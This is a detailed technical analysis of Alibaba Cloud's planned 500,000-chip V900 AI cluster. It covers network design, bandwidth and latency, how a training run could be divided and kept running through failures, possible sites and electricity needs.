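Alibaba Cloud had begun large-scale trials of SNPO in the AL64 by September. The V900 was still months from mass production, so these trials probably used M890s or another company's chips. They can show whether the optics are reliable but would not test a supernode of 1,024 V900s.

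### Joining supernodes: HPN

Outside the supernode, data travels through network cards. The AL128 has one card for each AI chip, running at 400 to 800 Gb/s. The cards use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which copies data straight from one chip's memory to another's without going through the servers' main processors. In Zhongwei, the newer of the two M890 locations, Alibaba Cloud uses T-Head's own RDMA card, the Panmai 920 (磐脉920), as Mydrivers reported.

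The switches between the cards form the scale-out network, HPN. Alibaba Cloud's engineers described its first widely known version in 2024 at SIGCOMM, a leading computer networking conference. They designed it to handle the unusual traffic that AI training creates. An ordinary cloud network carries millions of small data streams, most below 10 Gb/s. In training, each server sends a few streams of up to 400 Gb/s in regular bursts, according to @Scale's *Alibaba HPN*, a summary of the work.

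Large streams cause congestion even when the network has enough total capacity. A switch usually has several equally good links towards a destination, and it picks one by running the stream's addresses through a formula (a hash) that makes the choice nearly random. This spreads millions of small streams evenly, but often not a few large ones. If eight streams each pick one of eight links at random, the chance that each gets its own link is only 0.24%. Two streams that share a link each run at half speed while another link sits idle, and during training the other chips may have to wait for the slow streams to finish.

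Several layers of switches can make this worse. If each layer uses the same formula, streams that collided in one layer tend to collide again in the next, and some links get no traffic. Engineers call this hash polarization.

HPN used two layers of switches to connect 15,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip), where a conventional design would need three. This left fewer choices along each path, so software could pick the path for each large stream instead of leaving it to chance. Alibaba's engineers also connected every server to two first-layer switches, so that the failure of one switch would not cut the server off. By the time of the conference, Alibaba Cloud had been running the network for more than eight months.

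### Layers, planes and the limit of 500,000

The number of chips that two layers of switches can connect depends mainly on how many ports each switch has. If every switch has *n* ports, each lower switch uses half its ports for chips and half for links to the upper layer. Each upper switch can reach *n* lower switches, so two layers can connect *n* × *n*/2 chips at full bandwidth.

A switch of a given capacity can have a few fast ports or many slow ones. The largest switch chips that went on sale in 2025 have a capacity of 102.4 Tb/s, enough for 256 ports of 400 Gb/s. Two layers of such switches could connect 32,768 AI chips. If each switch instead had 1,024 ports of 100 Gb/s, two layers could connect 524,288 AI chips, but each would have a quarter of the bandwidth.

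Parallel planes restore the lost bandwidth. A plane is a complete network with its own switches, and each chip has a link to every plane. With four planes of 100 Gb/s, a chip gets 400 Gb/s, and the limit stays at 524,288 chips. The SIGCOMM design already had two planes. The network card or its software has to spread traffic evenly over the planes. If a switch fails, the chips attached to it lose only the bandwidth of one plane.

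The limits that Alibaba states for its two latest networks lie very close to the results of this formula.

| Ports per switch | Chips in two layers | Alibaba's stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32,768 | – |
| 512 | 131,072 | 130,000 (HPN 8.0) |
| 1,024 | 524,288 | 500,000 (new network) |

Alibaba has not published the layout of the new network, so this match is an inference. But Huawei has described its two-layer network with four planes, which reaches 512,000 chips, according to Yang Liang (杨亮, 2026), in *华为在2026全联接大会发布昇腾960超节点，采用NPO技术*. Alibaba probably got 500,000 from the same arithmetic and rounded down.

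A network of this kind would be large but buildable. At its maximum size, each plane needs 1,024 lower and 512 upper switches, so four planes need about 6,100. Alibaba Cloud could start with a fraction of these and add the rest over several years.

### What counts as one cluster?

The stated size of HPN has grown quickly, though not always consistently. China Daily (2024) reported that HPN 7.0 could connect more than 100,000 GPUs, although two layers of the SIGCOMM design connected only 15,000. Alibaba Cloud Infrastructure's *How Alibaba Cloud’s AI Infra Predictable Network Is Redefining Large-Model Training* gives a limit of 100,000 chips for HPN 8.0, which Alibaba Cloud presented in September 2025. Zhong reported that by August 2026 the limit was 130,000 chips, expandable to a million.

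The older network's limit of a million chips and the new cluster's 500,000 probably measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean a step back. HPN 7.0 could connect 15,000 chips with two layers of switches and about seven times as many in total. HPN 8.0 has the same pattern, with 130,000 and a million. The larger numbers presumably require a third layer of switches, or links that join several networks. Such links usually have much less bandwidth per chip, because full bandwidth across a whole site is expensive.

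On this reading, the new network's 500,000 chips should be compared with HPN 8.0's 130,000, and the size of a cluster would nearly quadruple. Alibaba's wording fits this reading, since it uses "single cluster" for both numbers and mentions an extension only for the one million figure.

Alibaba's engineers also treat linked clusters as separate ones. In slides from March 2026, Alibaba (2026) describes AI traffic shifting from within clusters to between them and mentions connections among ten HPN 7.0 clusters. Joining them took 380 blocks of 65,536 network addresses each, or about 25 million in total, because chips in different clusters could no longer reuse the same addresses. Ten clusters of 15,000 chips would hold 150,000, consistent with Alibaba Cloud's earlier claim of "more than 100,000" for HPN 7.0.

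A job can therefore use more chips than one cluster holds, if it can tolerate the slower links. A customer who rents 64 chips in a 500,000-chip cluster gets no benefit from most of the network. The cluster's size matters only for running very large jobs and for letting Alibaba Cloud place many smaller jobs wherever chips are free.

### How much bandwidth would each chip have?

Wu Jiesheng said at Apsara that the upcoming architecture would have 200 petabits per second of communication bandwidth and a delay of 6 microseconds. IT168's report does not define either number.

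If the 200 Pb/s covers all 500,000 chips, each gets 400 Gb/s, or 50 GB/s. That is a believable speed for a network card, the lower end of the range that Alibaba Cloud gave for the AL128, and what four planes of 100 Gb/s would provide. Other readings fit less well. The scale-up links of 500,000 V900s would add up to 4,800 Pb/s, 24 times the stated figure, and those of a single 1,024-chip supernode to only about 10 Pb/s. With a full 800 Gb/s per chip, 200 Pb/s would be enough for 250,000 chips, so it could describe a cluster half the maximum size.

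If a V900 had 50 GB/s of bandwidth outside its supernode, it would have 24 times as much inside. Copying all 216 GB of its memory to another chip would take 0.18 seconds within the supernode and 4.3 seconds across the cluster.

The ratio changes if only one of the two figures includes traffic in both directions. Makers of network equipment normally give the speed in one direction, so a 400 Gb/s port can send 400 Gb/s while receiving 400 Gb/s. Makers of AI chips often add the two directions together. For example, the 1.8 TB/s scale-up bandwidth of Nvidia's Blackwell chips is 900 GB/s each way. If T-Head calculated the V900's 1,200 GB/s the same way, the chip can send 600 GB/s within its supernode, and the ratio falls to 12 to 1. If the 200 Pb/s includes both directions and the 1,200 GB/s is for one direction, the ratio rises to 48 to 1, but that combination would be unusual.

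The published details of the M890 don't show whether its 800 GB/s counts one direction or both. A supernode needs 16 ICN switches if the figure counts one direction, or eight if it counts both. Alibaba Cloud's AL128 has eight switch trays with "one or two" switch chips in each, so it could accommodate either number. Nvidia's practice makes 12 to 1 somewhat more likely than 24 to 1.

Neither ratio would be unusual. A Blackwell chip with a 400 Gb/s network card has 18 times as much bandwidth inside its supernode as outside. Engineers accept such gaps because they can arrange a training job so that the chips exchanging the most data are in the same supernode. A supernode of 1,024 chips gives them far more room to do this than one of 64, which may help the V900 cluster more than extra scale-out bandwidth would.

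### Is 6 microseconds fast?

Six microseconds is 40 times the upper limit for delay within an M890 supernode, and it is not especially short for a data-center network. Li (李, 2026) reports in *攻克大模型算力互联关键技术，国产 IBGDA 实现规模化落地* that a network from the computer maker Sugon has a delay of 260 nanoseconds per switch and less than 1 microsecond for the three switches on a typical path through two layers. Li says this is about 63% less than the delay of the usual Ethernet-based form of RDMA, which Alibaba Cloud's scale-out network uses. That implies a delay of somewhat less than 3 microseconds for the Ethernet-based form.

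Long fibers could explain the rest of the delay. Half a million chips fill a very large building or several smaller ones, and light takes 3 microseconds to cover 600 meters of fiber. Six microseconds would be a reasonable maximum between two chips at opposite ends of the site, but a slow average between neighboring racks. Wu may also have meant the time for a message and its reply, in which case each direction takes only 3 microseconds.

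If the 6-microsecond delay does apply to every pair of chips, all 500,000 would have to be on one site, within about a kilometer of each other. Light travels about 1,200 meters through fiber in that time, and the switches and network cards use up part of it. Wu also spoke of developing towards "wide-area supernodes" (广域超节点), which suggests that Alibaba Cloud wants to connect more distant sites later, but no network could connect them with so short a delay.

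Delay matters most for small messages. At 50 GB/s, a chip needs 6 microseconds just to send 300 kilobytes. The delay adds little to the total time for much larger messages, such as the corrections to a model's parameters, but makes up most of it for much smaller ones. The traffic between the experts of a mixture-of-experts model consists of many small messages, which is a good reason to keep the experts within one supernode. According to Alibaba's March slides, a common method of separating cloud customers' traffic adds a delay of only 1 microsecond but slows training on 1,000 GPUs by 1%.

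### How far along are the parts?

| Part | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ICN Switch 1.0 and 64-chip M890 supernodes | In commercial use in Ulanqab and Zhongwei |
| Panmai 920 network card | In commercial use in Zhongwei |
| HPN 8.0 | In use under the M890 service, at an undisclosed size |
| SNPO and the AL64 server | Launched, with large-scale trials since September at the latest |
| Supernode of 1,024 chips | Announced |
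| Scale-out network for 500,000 chips | Announced |

Alibaba Cloud presented HPN 8.0 in September 2025, and it was carrying a paid service by August 2026, 11 months later. As a rough guide, the same pace would put the new network in service around August 2027, a few months after the planned start of V900 production.

The optical links are the least proven part. Yang, who has every reason to be optimistic, concedes in an article on Lightelligence that the performance, reliability and cost of near-packaged optics still have to be proven before mass use, and that suppliers have to learn to work together. If SNPO is late, Alibaba Cloud could connect V900s in copper-linked groups of 64, as it does with the M890. A full cluster would then have about 7,800 supernodes instead of 488, and much more of its traffic would use the slower network.

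## Could one training run use all 500,000 chips?

One training run could in principle use all 500,000 chips, but the last few hundred thousand would add much less than the first hundred thousand. A model with 10 trillion parameters fits in one or a few V900 supernodes, so a run on the full cluster would have to train hundreds of copies side by side. At the failure rates of past training runs, some part would also break every few minutes. The largest training test with published measurements used about 98,000 chips. Alibaba would more likely divide such a cluster among many jobs.

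### How engineers divide a training run

Large runs usually combine four methods of dividing the work.

Tensor parallelism splits a single multiplication across chips. The model represents each token (piece of text) as a list of numbers, and each layer multiplies this list by large tables of parameters. Each chip holds a slice of a table and computes part of the result. Several times per layer, the chips have to combine their parts before the calculation can continue.

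Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts and back. Different tokens use different experts, so a popular expert can overload its chip while other chips are underused.

Pipeline parallelism splits the model by depth. One group of chips holds the first layers and passes its results to the group with the next layers. Software feeds in the text in small portions to keep all groups busy, but some still sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties. In a simple schedule with four groups and 16 portions, each group is idle 16% of the time (3/19). With 64 portions, this falls to about 4%.

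Data parallelism copies the whole model. In each round of training, called a step, every copy processes different text and computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the correction for each parameter. The copies then average their gradients and apply the same correction, so they stay identical.

Suppose a model has 100 layers and represents each token as 16,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32 kilobytes. With four exchanges per layer, tensor parallelism has to combine about 13 megabytes of results per token. A pipeline sends only 64 kilobytes per token across each boundary between groups (once forward and once back), 200 times less, so it can use the slower network, while tensor parallelism needs the scale-up network.

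| Method | What the chips exchange | How often | Network in a V900 cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Partial results | Several times per layer | Scale-up |
| Expert | Tokens on their way to and from experts | Twice per expert layer, in each direction through the model | Scale-up |
| Pipeline | Results at the boundary between groups | Once per portion of text, in each direction | Either |
| Data | Gradients for all parameters | Once per step | Scale-out |

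*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster spread over several buildings, where a message to another building takes 30 times as long as one within a rack. Meta's engineers likewise keep each copy of the model within one building and send only gradients between buildings.

Training on a large supernode still has bottlenecks. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on Huawei's 384-chip supernode, and lists memory and the traffic between experts among the main bottlenecks.

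### A 10-trillion-parameter model on the full cluster

Training usually takes 16 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter itself, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the parameter and eight for the two running averages. The total of 160 TB fits in one supernode of 1,024 V900s, which has 221 TB of memory, leaving about 60 GB per chip for intermediate results. This may be enough for short texts, but long ones could require at least one more supernode. Software can also save memory by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them later, but this requires extra arithmetic.

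The full cluster would train 488 copies of the model if each copy ran on one supernode, or 122 if each were spread across four supernodes joined by a pipeline.

All the text that the copies read in one step forms a batch, and enlarging the batch brings diminishing returns. The gradient from a small batch is noisy because it depends on which texts the batch happens to contain. Averaging over four times as much text halves the noise. While the noise is large, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps the model needs. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, the gradient is already accurate and more text hardly improves it, so the run needs almost as many steps as before and most of the added computation is wasted.

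*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula from an earlier study, in which the critical batch size depends mainly on the number of training tokens *D*:

*B* = 22.91 × *D*^0.47

For 35 trillion tokens, the formula gives a batch of about 53 million tokens. Divided among 488 copies, that is 109,000 tokens per copy at each step, or only 106 tokens for each of the 500,000 chips. The paper applied the formula to runs of at most 152 billion tokens, so this is a long extrapolation and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

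Such a small batch would keep the full cluster busy for less than a second. This estimate assumes that 3% of the model's 10 trillion parameters are active for each token, similar to the share in recent Chinese models. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so a batch of 53 million tokens needs roughly 10^20 operations. At 1 PFLOP/s per V900 and 30% utilization, 500,000 chips would process it in about 0.64 seconds.

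The copies also have to exchange gradients. With one copy per supernode, each chip has gradients for nearly 10 billion parameters, or about 20 GB at 16 bits. The standard method of averaging sends roughly twice that amount, which takes 0.8 seconds at 50 GB/s. The chips can do part of this exchange during the arithmetic, but on 500,000 chips the exchange would take longer than the arithmetic. On 100,000 chips, the arithmetic for the same batch would take 3.2 seconds, long enough to overlap with most of the exchange.

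Alibaba could reduce this problem by spreading each copy of the model over four supernodes. Each chip would then send a quarter as many gradients, and the exchange would take 0.2 seconds. However, the chips would spend some time waiting for other stages of the pipeline.

More training text would also help, because the critical batch size grows with it. ByteDance's AI team estimates that leading foreign laboratories may use nearly 200 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips*. With that much text, the formula gives about 120 million tokens per batch, and the full cluster would take 1.5 seconds to do the arithmetic for one step.

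Researchers disagree about whether oversized batches also make the finished model worse. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* treats the critical batch size as a threshold above which performance suffers. *Adaptive Batch Size Schedules for Distributed Training of Language Models* (2024) cites experiments that found no such harm when researchers tuned the training settings carefully. The disagreement may depend partly on what is held fixed, since a larger batch means fewer corrections to the model when the amount of text stays the same. In either case, adding chips brings diminishing returns.

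The useful batch size also changes during a run. Meta trained Llama 3, its 2024 language model, with small batches at first and larger ones later. A run on the V900 cluster could likewise start on some of the chips and add more as the batches grow.

### How often would something fail?

Chips in a conventional run have to stay synchronized, so one failure stops them all. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3, whose figures *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) discusses, counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 500,000 chips would stop about every six minutes.

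Newer estimates fall on both sides of this figure. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. With the usual eight GPUs per server, this is about 40% below the Llama 3 rate. But for 100,000 GPUs they give one failure every 18 minutes, nearly three times the smaller job's rate per GPU. They call this number an estimate in one passage and production data in another. Larger jobs may well fail more often per chip because they use more network layers.

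*FFTrainer* (2025) starts from the lifetime of a single GPU, typically 80,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, and leaves out all other equipment.

| Basis | Interval in the original | Same rate with 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 3.1 hours | 6 minutes |
| Meta's later job, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.6 hours | 10 minutes |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
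| Lifetime of one GPU | 80,000–100,000 hours | 10–12 minutes |

All four rows describe GPUs, mostly Nvidia's H100. Nobody outside Alibaba knows how often a V900 fails, and its supernodes would depend on more than a million new optical modules.

Memory was the most common cause of interruptions in Meta's later job, at 23%, while network switches and cables caused 5%. Some faults are harder to find because the job keeps running after a chip returns a wrong number. Meta traced 37 interruptions from such errors to seven servers, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped to huge values.

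### Keeping the run alive

The basic protection is a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the parameters, the running averages and everything else the software needs to resume. After a failure, engineers replace the broken machine, load the last checkpoint and repeat the lost steps.

This works well on tens of thousands of chips. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs spent 95–97% of its time on useful training. With 100,000 GPUs, restarting took up to 10 minutes, partly because setting up all the connections took about 200 seconds with 98,000 GPUs, up from 17 seconds with 16,000. If a failure occurs every 18 minutes and each restart takes 10, the cluster trains only 44% of the time.

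The method would not work on 500,000 chips, because a job that fails every six minutes and needs 10 minutes to restart would make almost no progress. Meta writes a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, and a run that kept failing after six minutes would almost never reach the next checkpoint.

Spare chips shorten the restart. Without them, Meta's system took up to five minutes to find replacements, so engineers now keep a few GPUs ready. In a V900 cluster, the spares would have to be in the same supernode as the chips they replace, because a spare elsewhere could connect to the other chips in that supernode only over the slower network. If each supernode used 1,000 chips and kept 24 as spares, the cluster would have nearly 12,000 spares.

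The bigger gain comes from restarting only the copy that failed. Salpekar and colleagues tested this once, briefly, on 98,000 H100s training 12 copies of a model with several trillion parameters. When they shut one copy down, the other 11 paused, dropped it from the exchange and went on. The failed copy later fetched the current state directly from a healthy one. It joined the next exchange with a gradient of zero, so it received the same correction as the others without contributing to it.

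They calculate that this raises useful training time from 44% to 80%, assuming a total pause of three minutes per failure. The pauses they measured were longer, about three minutes when the copy dropped out and another 100 seconds when it came back. The three-minute total seems to rely on two fixes they had not yet tested at full size. With the measured pauses, the same calculation gives about 72%.

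Even this would not be good enough for 500,000 chips, because a three-minute pause every six minutes would waste half the cluster's time. Alibaba would have to cut the pause to around 30 seconds, which would waste about 8% of the time. That may be possible, since a full minute of Meta's pause was a timeout used to confirm that a GPU had failed. Meta also has a diagnostic tool that finishes its analysis in under five seconds. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate failures, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

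Having many copies helps because each one provides a smaller share of the computing power. Losing one of 488 copies removes only 0.2% of it, compared with 8% for one of 12. If repairs took 10 minutes, one or two copies would be missing at any moment. This would make the batch slightly smaller, which seems harmless. In Meta's experiments with small models on 256 GPUs, removing copies caused brief fluctuations but no noticeable difference by the end of training.

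### The largest runs so far

Meta's 98,000-GPU test reached about 450 TFLOP/s per chip, or 45% of the H100's peak, which shows that a job of this size can run efficiently between failures. Salpekar and colleagues also write that developers have used 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs to train models since Llama 3, but they base this on company announcements and press reports. Laboratories now rarely publish such details, so larger runs may have taken place.

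The largest known training run on Chinese chips produced LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that the delivery company Meituan released in June 2026. The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips* quotes Meituan describing a "50,000-chip domestic compute cluster". xyzlabs's *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* says Meituan never officially gave the number of chips. The model's documentation does omit it, but The Standard's *Chinas Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* also attributes the figure to a company statement, so it probably comes from Meituan.

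The figure of 50,000 chips is also consistent with the rest of Meituan's account. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* documentation reports "millions of accelerator-days" of training on more than 35 trillion tokens. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's technical description, puts the training time at more than a month. Fifty thousand chips would reach 2 million accelerator-days in 40 days.

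Meituan says it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint to undo damage to the model. This is encouraging for Chinese hardware, though efficiency seems to have been low. LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion parameters per token, so training it on 35 trillion tokens took roughly 10^25 operations. The run used at least 2 million accelerator-days, so each chip averaged at most about 58 TFLOP/s.

Meituan has not named the chip. Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, reports that the company used Huawei's communication library, and outsiders suspect the Ascend 910C. Fifty-eight TFLOP/s would be about 15% of the peak speed of the 910B, the 910C's predecessor. The true utilization may be somewhat higher, because this estimate leaves out the arithmetic for relating distant parts of a text to each other.

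Other documented runs on Chinese chips are smaller. China Telecom trained its Xing 4 model on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, according to *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026). ByteDance has trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips but has not said how many it used.

### Is T-Head's software ready?

Alibaba can't simply adopt Meituan's methods, because Zhenwu chips need their own software. T-Head's software, SAIL, translates a developer's program into instructions for the chip, and T-Head released the SAIL code at a Shanghai conference on 18 July 2026, according to Yicai Global's *From Single Cards to Full Systems* (2026).

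T-Head says in The Next Web's *Alibaba open-sources its AI chip software stack at WAIC* that developers can adapt SAIL to the main AI frameworks in under seven days. In August, Zhong reported that customers can run common frameworks on the M890 without changing their code. One of them is Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for large training runs, which provides all four kinds of parallelism.

But compatibility only means that a program will run, not that it will run fast on 50,000 chips or recover well when one breaks. Xing 4's engineers had to redesign how they divided the model and even which cores of the servers' main processors did which task, though they used less than 2% as many chips as the V900 cluster could hold.

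Public evidence for Zhenwu chips is much stronger for inference than for training. Chen (陈, 2026) reports in *阿里云：真武芯片超节点已成功适配Qwen3.8* that a single M890 supernode serves Qwen3.8 with expert parallelism. Alibaba's training performance claims for the M890 are for driving and robotics models, which are usually far smaller than Qwen3.8. Circlo describes a cluster of 10,000 Zhenwu chips in southern China that works as one system, but doesn't describe a training run that used all of them.

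Neither T-Head nor Alibaba seems to have published the speed, utilization or failure rate of any large language model's training on Zhenwu chips, though Alibaba may have done such runs internally. Until it publishes results, Meituan's 50,000-chip run is the best guide to what Chinese hardware can do in a single job. A V900 run of even that size would be a considerable achievement for SAIL.

### One job or many?

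Operators of other very large clusters already divide them among several uses. In April 2026, SpaceX was training seven models at once on its Colossus 2 cluster in the United States, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). SpaceX has also agreed to supply Anthropic with computing power from about 325,000 GPUs.

Alibaba seems to plan to use the cluster for both training and inference. Its announcement covered both, and the company describes HPN 8.0 as a network they share. A training run on 100,000 V900s would occupy 98 supernodes and leave 390 for other work.

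Reinforcement learning could use many of the chips. In this later stage of training, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the training chips adjust the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, so it needs no gradients or running averages. At one byte per parameter, a 10-trillion-parameter model fits on 47 V900s, and one supernode could hold 21 copies.

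These copies hardly need to communicate, apart from receiving occasional parameter updates. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a failed group of generating chips can also reload the parameters and restart in under a minute, while the training chips need checkpoints. Half a million chips would therefore suit reinforcement learning much better than a single run of ordinary training.

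A full-cluster run would make most sense if Alibaba cared more about time than cost. If going from 100,000 to 500,000 chips made training only three times as fast, Alibaba would pay for two-thirds more chip time but have its model in a third of the time.

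## Where would the cluster stand, and how much electricity would it need?

Alibaba has not said where it would put a cluster of 500,000 V900s. The most likely place is a campus like those in Ulanqab and Zhongwei, where it already rents out M890 supernodes. The cluster would need roughly 0.6 to 1.2 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, assuming that each chip and its share of the servers and network draw 1 to 2 kilowatts. That is between a tenth and a quarter of Goldman Sachs's estimate of Alibaba Cloud's current capacity. The chips would fill several buildings, all within about a kilometer of each other if Alibaba's stated network delay applies to the whole cluster.

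### Candidate sites

Eddie Wu's keynote gave a worldwide total for 2032 but no locations, according to The Paper (澎湃新闻). The next day, Alibaba Cloud said it would open its first data centers in Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands within 12 months and expand in Malaysia, Germany, the United Arab Emirates and France, as Ma (2026) reported in *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand*. These sites are mainly meant to serve nearby customers, so none is an obvious location for half a million training chips. No site seems to have been linked to the V900 since.

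Zhenwu chips run in Shaoguan, in the southern province of Guangdong, as well as in Ulanqab and Zhongwei. Alibaba and China Telecom opened a data center in Shaoguan with 10,000 of the chips, according to Quartz (2026). Alibaba also has its own AI site in Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) puts the site's IT power (the electricity drawn by the computing equipment alone) at 169 megawatts (MW) and estimates that it uses Nvidia H20 chips.

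Ulanqab is the best-supported candidate for the site. Wang Zhaoyang, who heads Alibaba's data centers, said the Zhangjiakou area, which includes Zhangbei, was Alibaba Cloud's largest base in the years of ordinary cloud computing, but Ulanqab has pulled far ahead in the AI era. Chen's Chinese-language account of a visit in August describes a road past the data centers of more than 30 companies, many still under construction.

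### Why Inner Mongolia and Ningxia?

Wang told Ye (叶) that the main reason for building in Ulanqab is the price of electricity, about 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The city lies on open, windy grassland. A wind turbine there produces as much in a year as it would in 3,000 to 3,600 hours at full power, and a solar panel as much as in 1,500 to 1,800 hours. Western Inner Mongolia also has its own power grid, which is not run by the two companies that run the grid in the rest of China, and Ye attributes part of the price advantage to this. The average temperature is 4.3 °C, so outside air can do much of the cooling.

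Wang said that running the same facility in Ulanqab instead of another city saves 5 billion yuan a year in electricity, a claim that Chen also reported in *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*. That figure is hard to believe. All the data centers in the city together used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026), or 8 billion a year at that rate. Even if Alibaba owned all of them, electricity elsewhere would have to cost over 0.9 yuan per kilowatt-hour, three times the Ulanqab price, to save that much. Wang may have had a much larger future site in mind.

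Government policy also favors the west. In 2021 China launched "Eastern Data, Western Compute" (东数西算), a program to move computing from the crowded east, where most users live, to the west, where land and power are plentiful. Wang lists Ulanqab and Zhongwei among the popular locations for clusters of 10,000 chips or more. Over the next three to five years, he expects even larger clusters to move further west and many data centers for inference to be built near the big eastern cities.

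Ulanqab is also close enough to Beijing for most AI work. The two are about 350 km apart, and a message takes 4.2 milliseconds to go there and back. That delay can be too long for stock trading or games, but a user who waits several seconds for a language model's answer won't notice it. Engineers can get there from Beijing by train in two hours.

Much less is public about Zhongwei. It has the same new type of building, and its M890 service is only days old.

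### The buildings

Alibaba Cloud calls its current data-center design CUBE 5.0. Factories build the power, cooling, security, control and fire-protection systems into containers, which cranes stack on site. About 90% of the equipment in these systems comes as modules, compared with 30% in earlier designs, according to 东方财富网's *阿里云缩短工期 100天造一座数据中心* (2026). Alibaba Cloud tested the design in Ulanqab and Zhongwei, and its M890 supernodes in Ulanqab are in a CUBE 5.0 building.

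Alibaba says it can deliver a large AI data center this way in 100 days, while the usual time in China is six to 12 months. Factory work and site preparation take 30 days, installation 50 and testing 20. But the 100 days start when the building's shell (or a stack of containers) is ready and end before the servers arrive. The count excludes the land, installing the chips and presumably the connection to the grid, which for a site of around a gigawatt could easily take longer than everything else.

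CUBE 5.0 also distributes high-voltage direct current throughout the building and needs about half as many transformers. The grid supplies alternating current, but chips and batteries need direct current, and each conversion wastes some energy. Operators can switch between air and liquid cooling. The trade publication DCD relays a guess that the liquid version uses cold plates, which are metal blocks that sit directly on the chips and carry coolant. V900 servers would probably need the liquid version, because 64 chips in one rack, at 1 to 2 kilowatts each, produce as much heat as several dozen electric room heaters.

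Wang says the buildings can house at least three generations of chips, or be used for at least ten years. T-Head now plans a new chip roughly every year, so he must mean three rounds of replacing the installed hardware, each lasting three years or more. If he is right, halls that Alibaba builds for the M890 today could later house V900s or their successors.

Alibaba puts the share of green electricity in Ulanqab at 90%. Alibaba Group's *Green cloud computing* gives an average of 73.6% for the company's self-built data centers and a goal of 100% clean electricity from 2030. The 90% is most likely a yearly average, since the wind figures above are equivalent to turbines running at full power only 34–41% of the time. A cluster that draws 0.9 GW around the clock uses 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, as much as about 2.4 GW of Ulanqab's wind turbines produce. On calm nights the grid would have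 to supply the cluster from batteries or other power stations. Wang says the coordination of computing and power supply in China is at an early stage.

### How much power would 500,000 chips draw?

The V900's power draw has not been published. The much slower 810E draws 400 watts, and the memory, processors, network cards, switches and optical modules around each chip also need electricity. A total of 1 to 2 kilowatts per chip therefore seems a reasonable assumption.

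Cooling and electrical losses add to the electricity the computing equipment uses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as a data center's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. Alibaba's self-built data centers average 1.187, or about 20% overhead. For CUBE 5.0, the company claims a PUE of at most 1.15 with air cooling and 1.10 with liquid cooling, which would lower the totals slightly.

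| IT power per chip | 500,000 chips | With 20% overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kW | 0.5 GW | 0.6 GW |
| 1.5 kW | 0.75 GW | 0.9 GW |
| 2 kW | 1 GW | 1.2 GW |

The assumed power per chip can be checked against another campus in Ulanqab, run by the data-center operator VNET. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that the campus has 221 MW of IT power and the computing speed of 123,000 H100s, or 1.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch believes the chips are Huawei's Ascend 910C, which combines two 910B-type processors and so reaches 0.7 to 0.8 H100-equivalents. Each 910C would then account for about 1.3 to 1.5 kilowatts, near the middle of the assumed range.

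If V900s were as efficient as these 910Cs and each matched one H100, the cluster would need 0.9 GW of IT power. A chip that goes into production in 2027 should be somewhat more efficient. This check is uncertain, though, because Epoch measured neither the power nor the computing speed. It infers the power from satellite images of cooling equipment, then uses assumptions about the chips to estimate computing speed from that power.

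The compute modules in Alibaba's AL64 server can each draw up to 3,500 watts, 看点时报 reported at the launch. This figure is a less conclusive check because Alibaba has not said how many chips a module holds.

| Chips per module | Maximum per chip | Modules for 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,500 W | 1.75 GW |
| 2 | 1,750 W | 0.88 GW |
| 4 | 875 W | 0.44 GW |

The older AL128 has trays of four chips. If an AL64 module is a similar tray, each chip could draw at most 875 watts, a quarter of the module's 3,500-watt limit. Switches, optics and network cards would bring the total per chip to above 1 kilowatt. Two chips per module would also fit the assumed range, near its top. With one chip per module, the cluster could need far more than 1.2 GW. But the 3,500-watt limit is for a server that has to accept chips from several makers, including future chips, and a V900 may draw much less.

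Alibaba's plans for its racks are consistent with the range too. According to Chen, AI racks are quickly approaching 100 kilowatts each, compared with 10 to 15 kilowatts in ordinary cloud data centers. Sixty-four V900s at 1 to 2 kilowatts each would draw 64 to 128 kilowatts.

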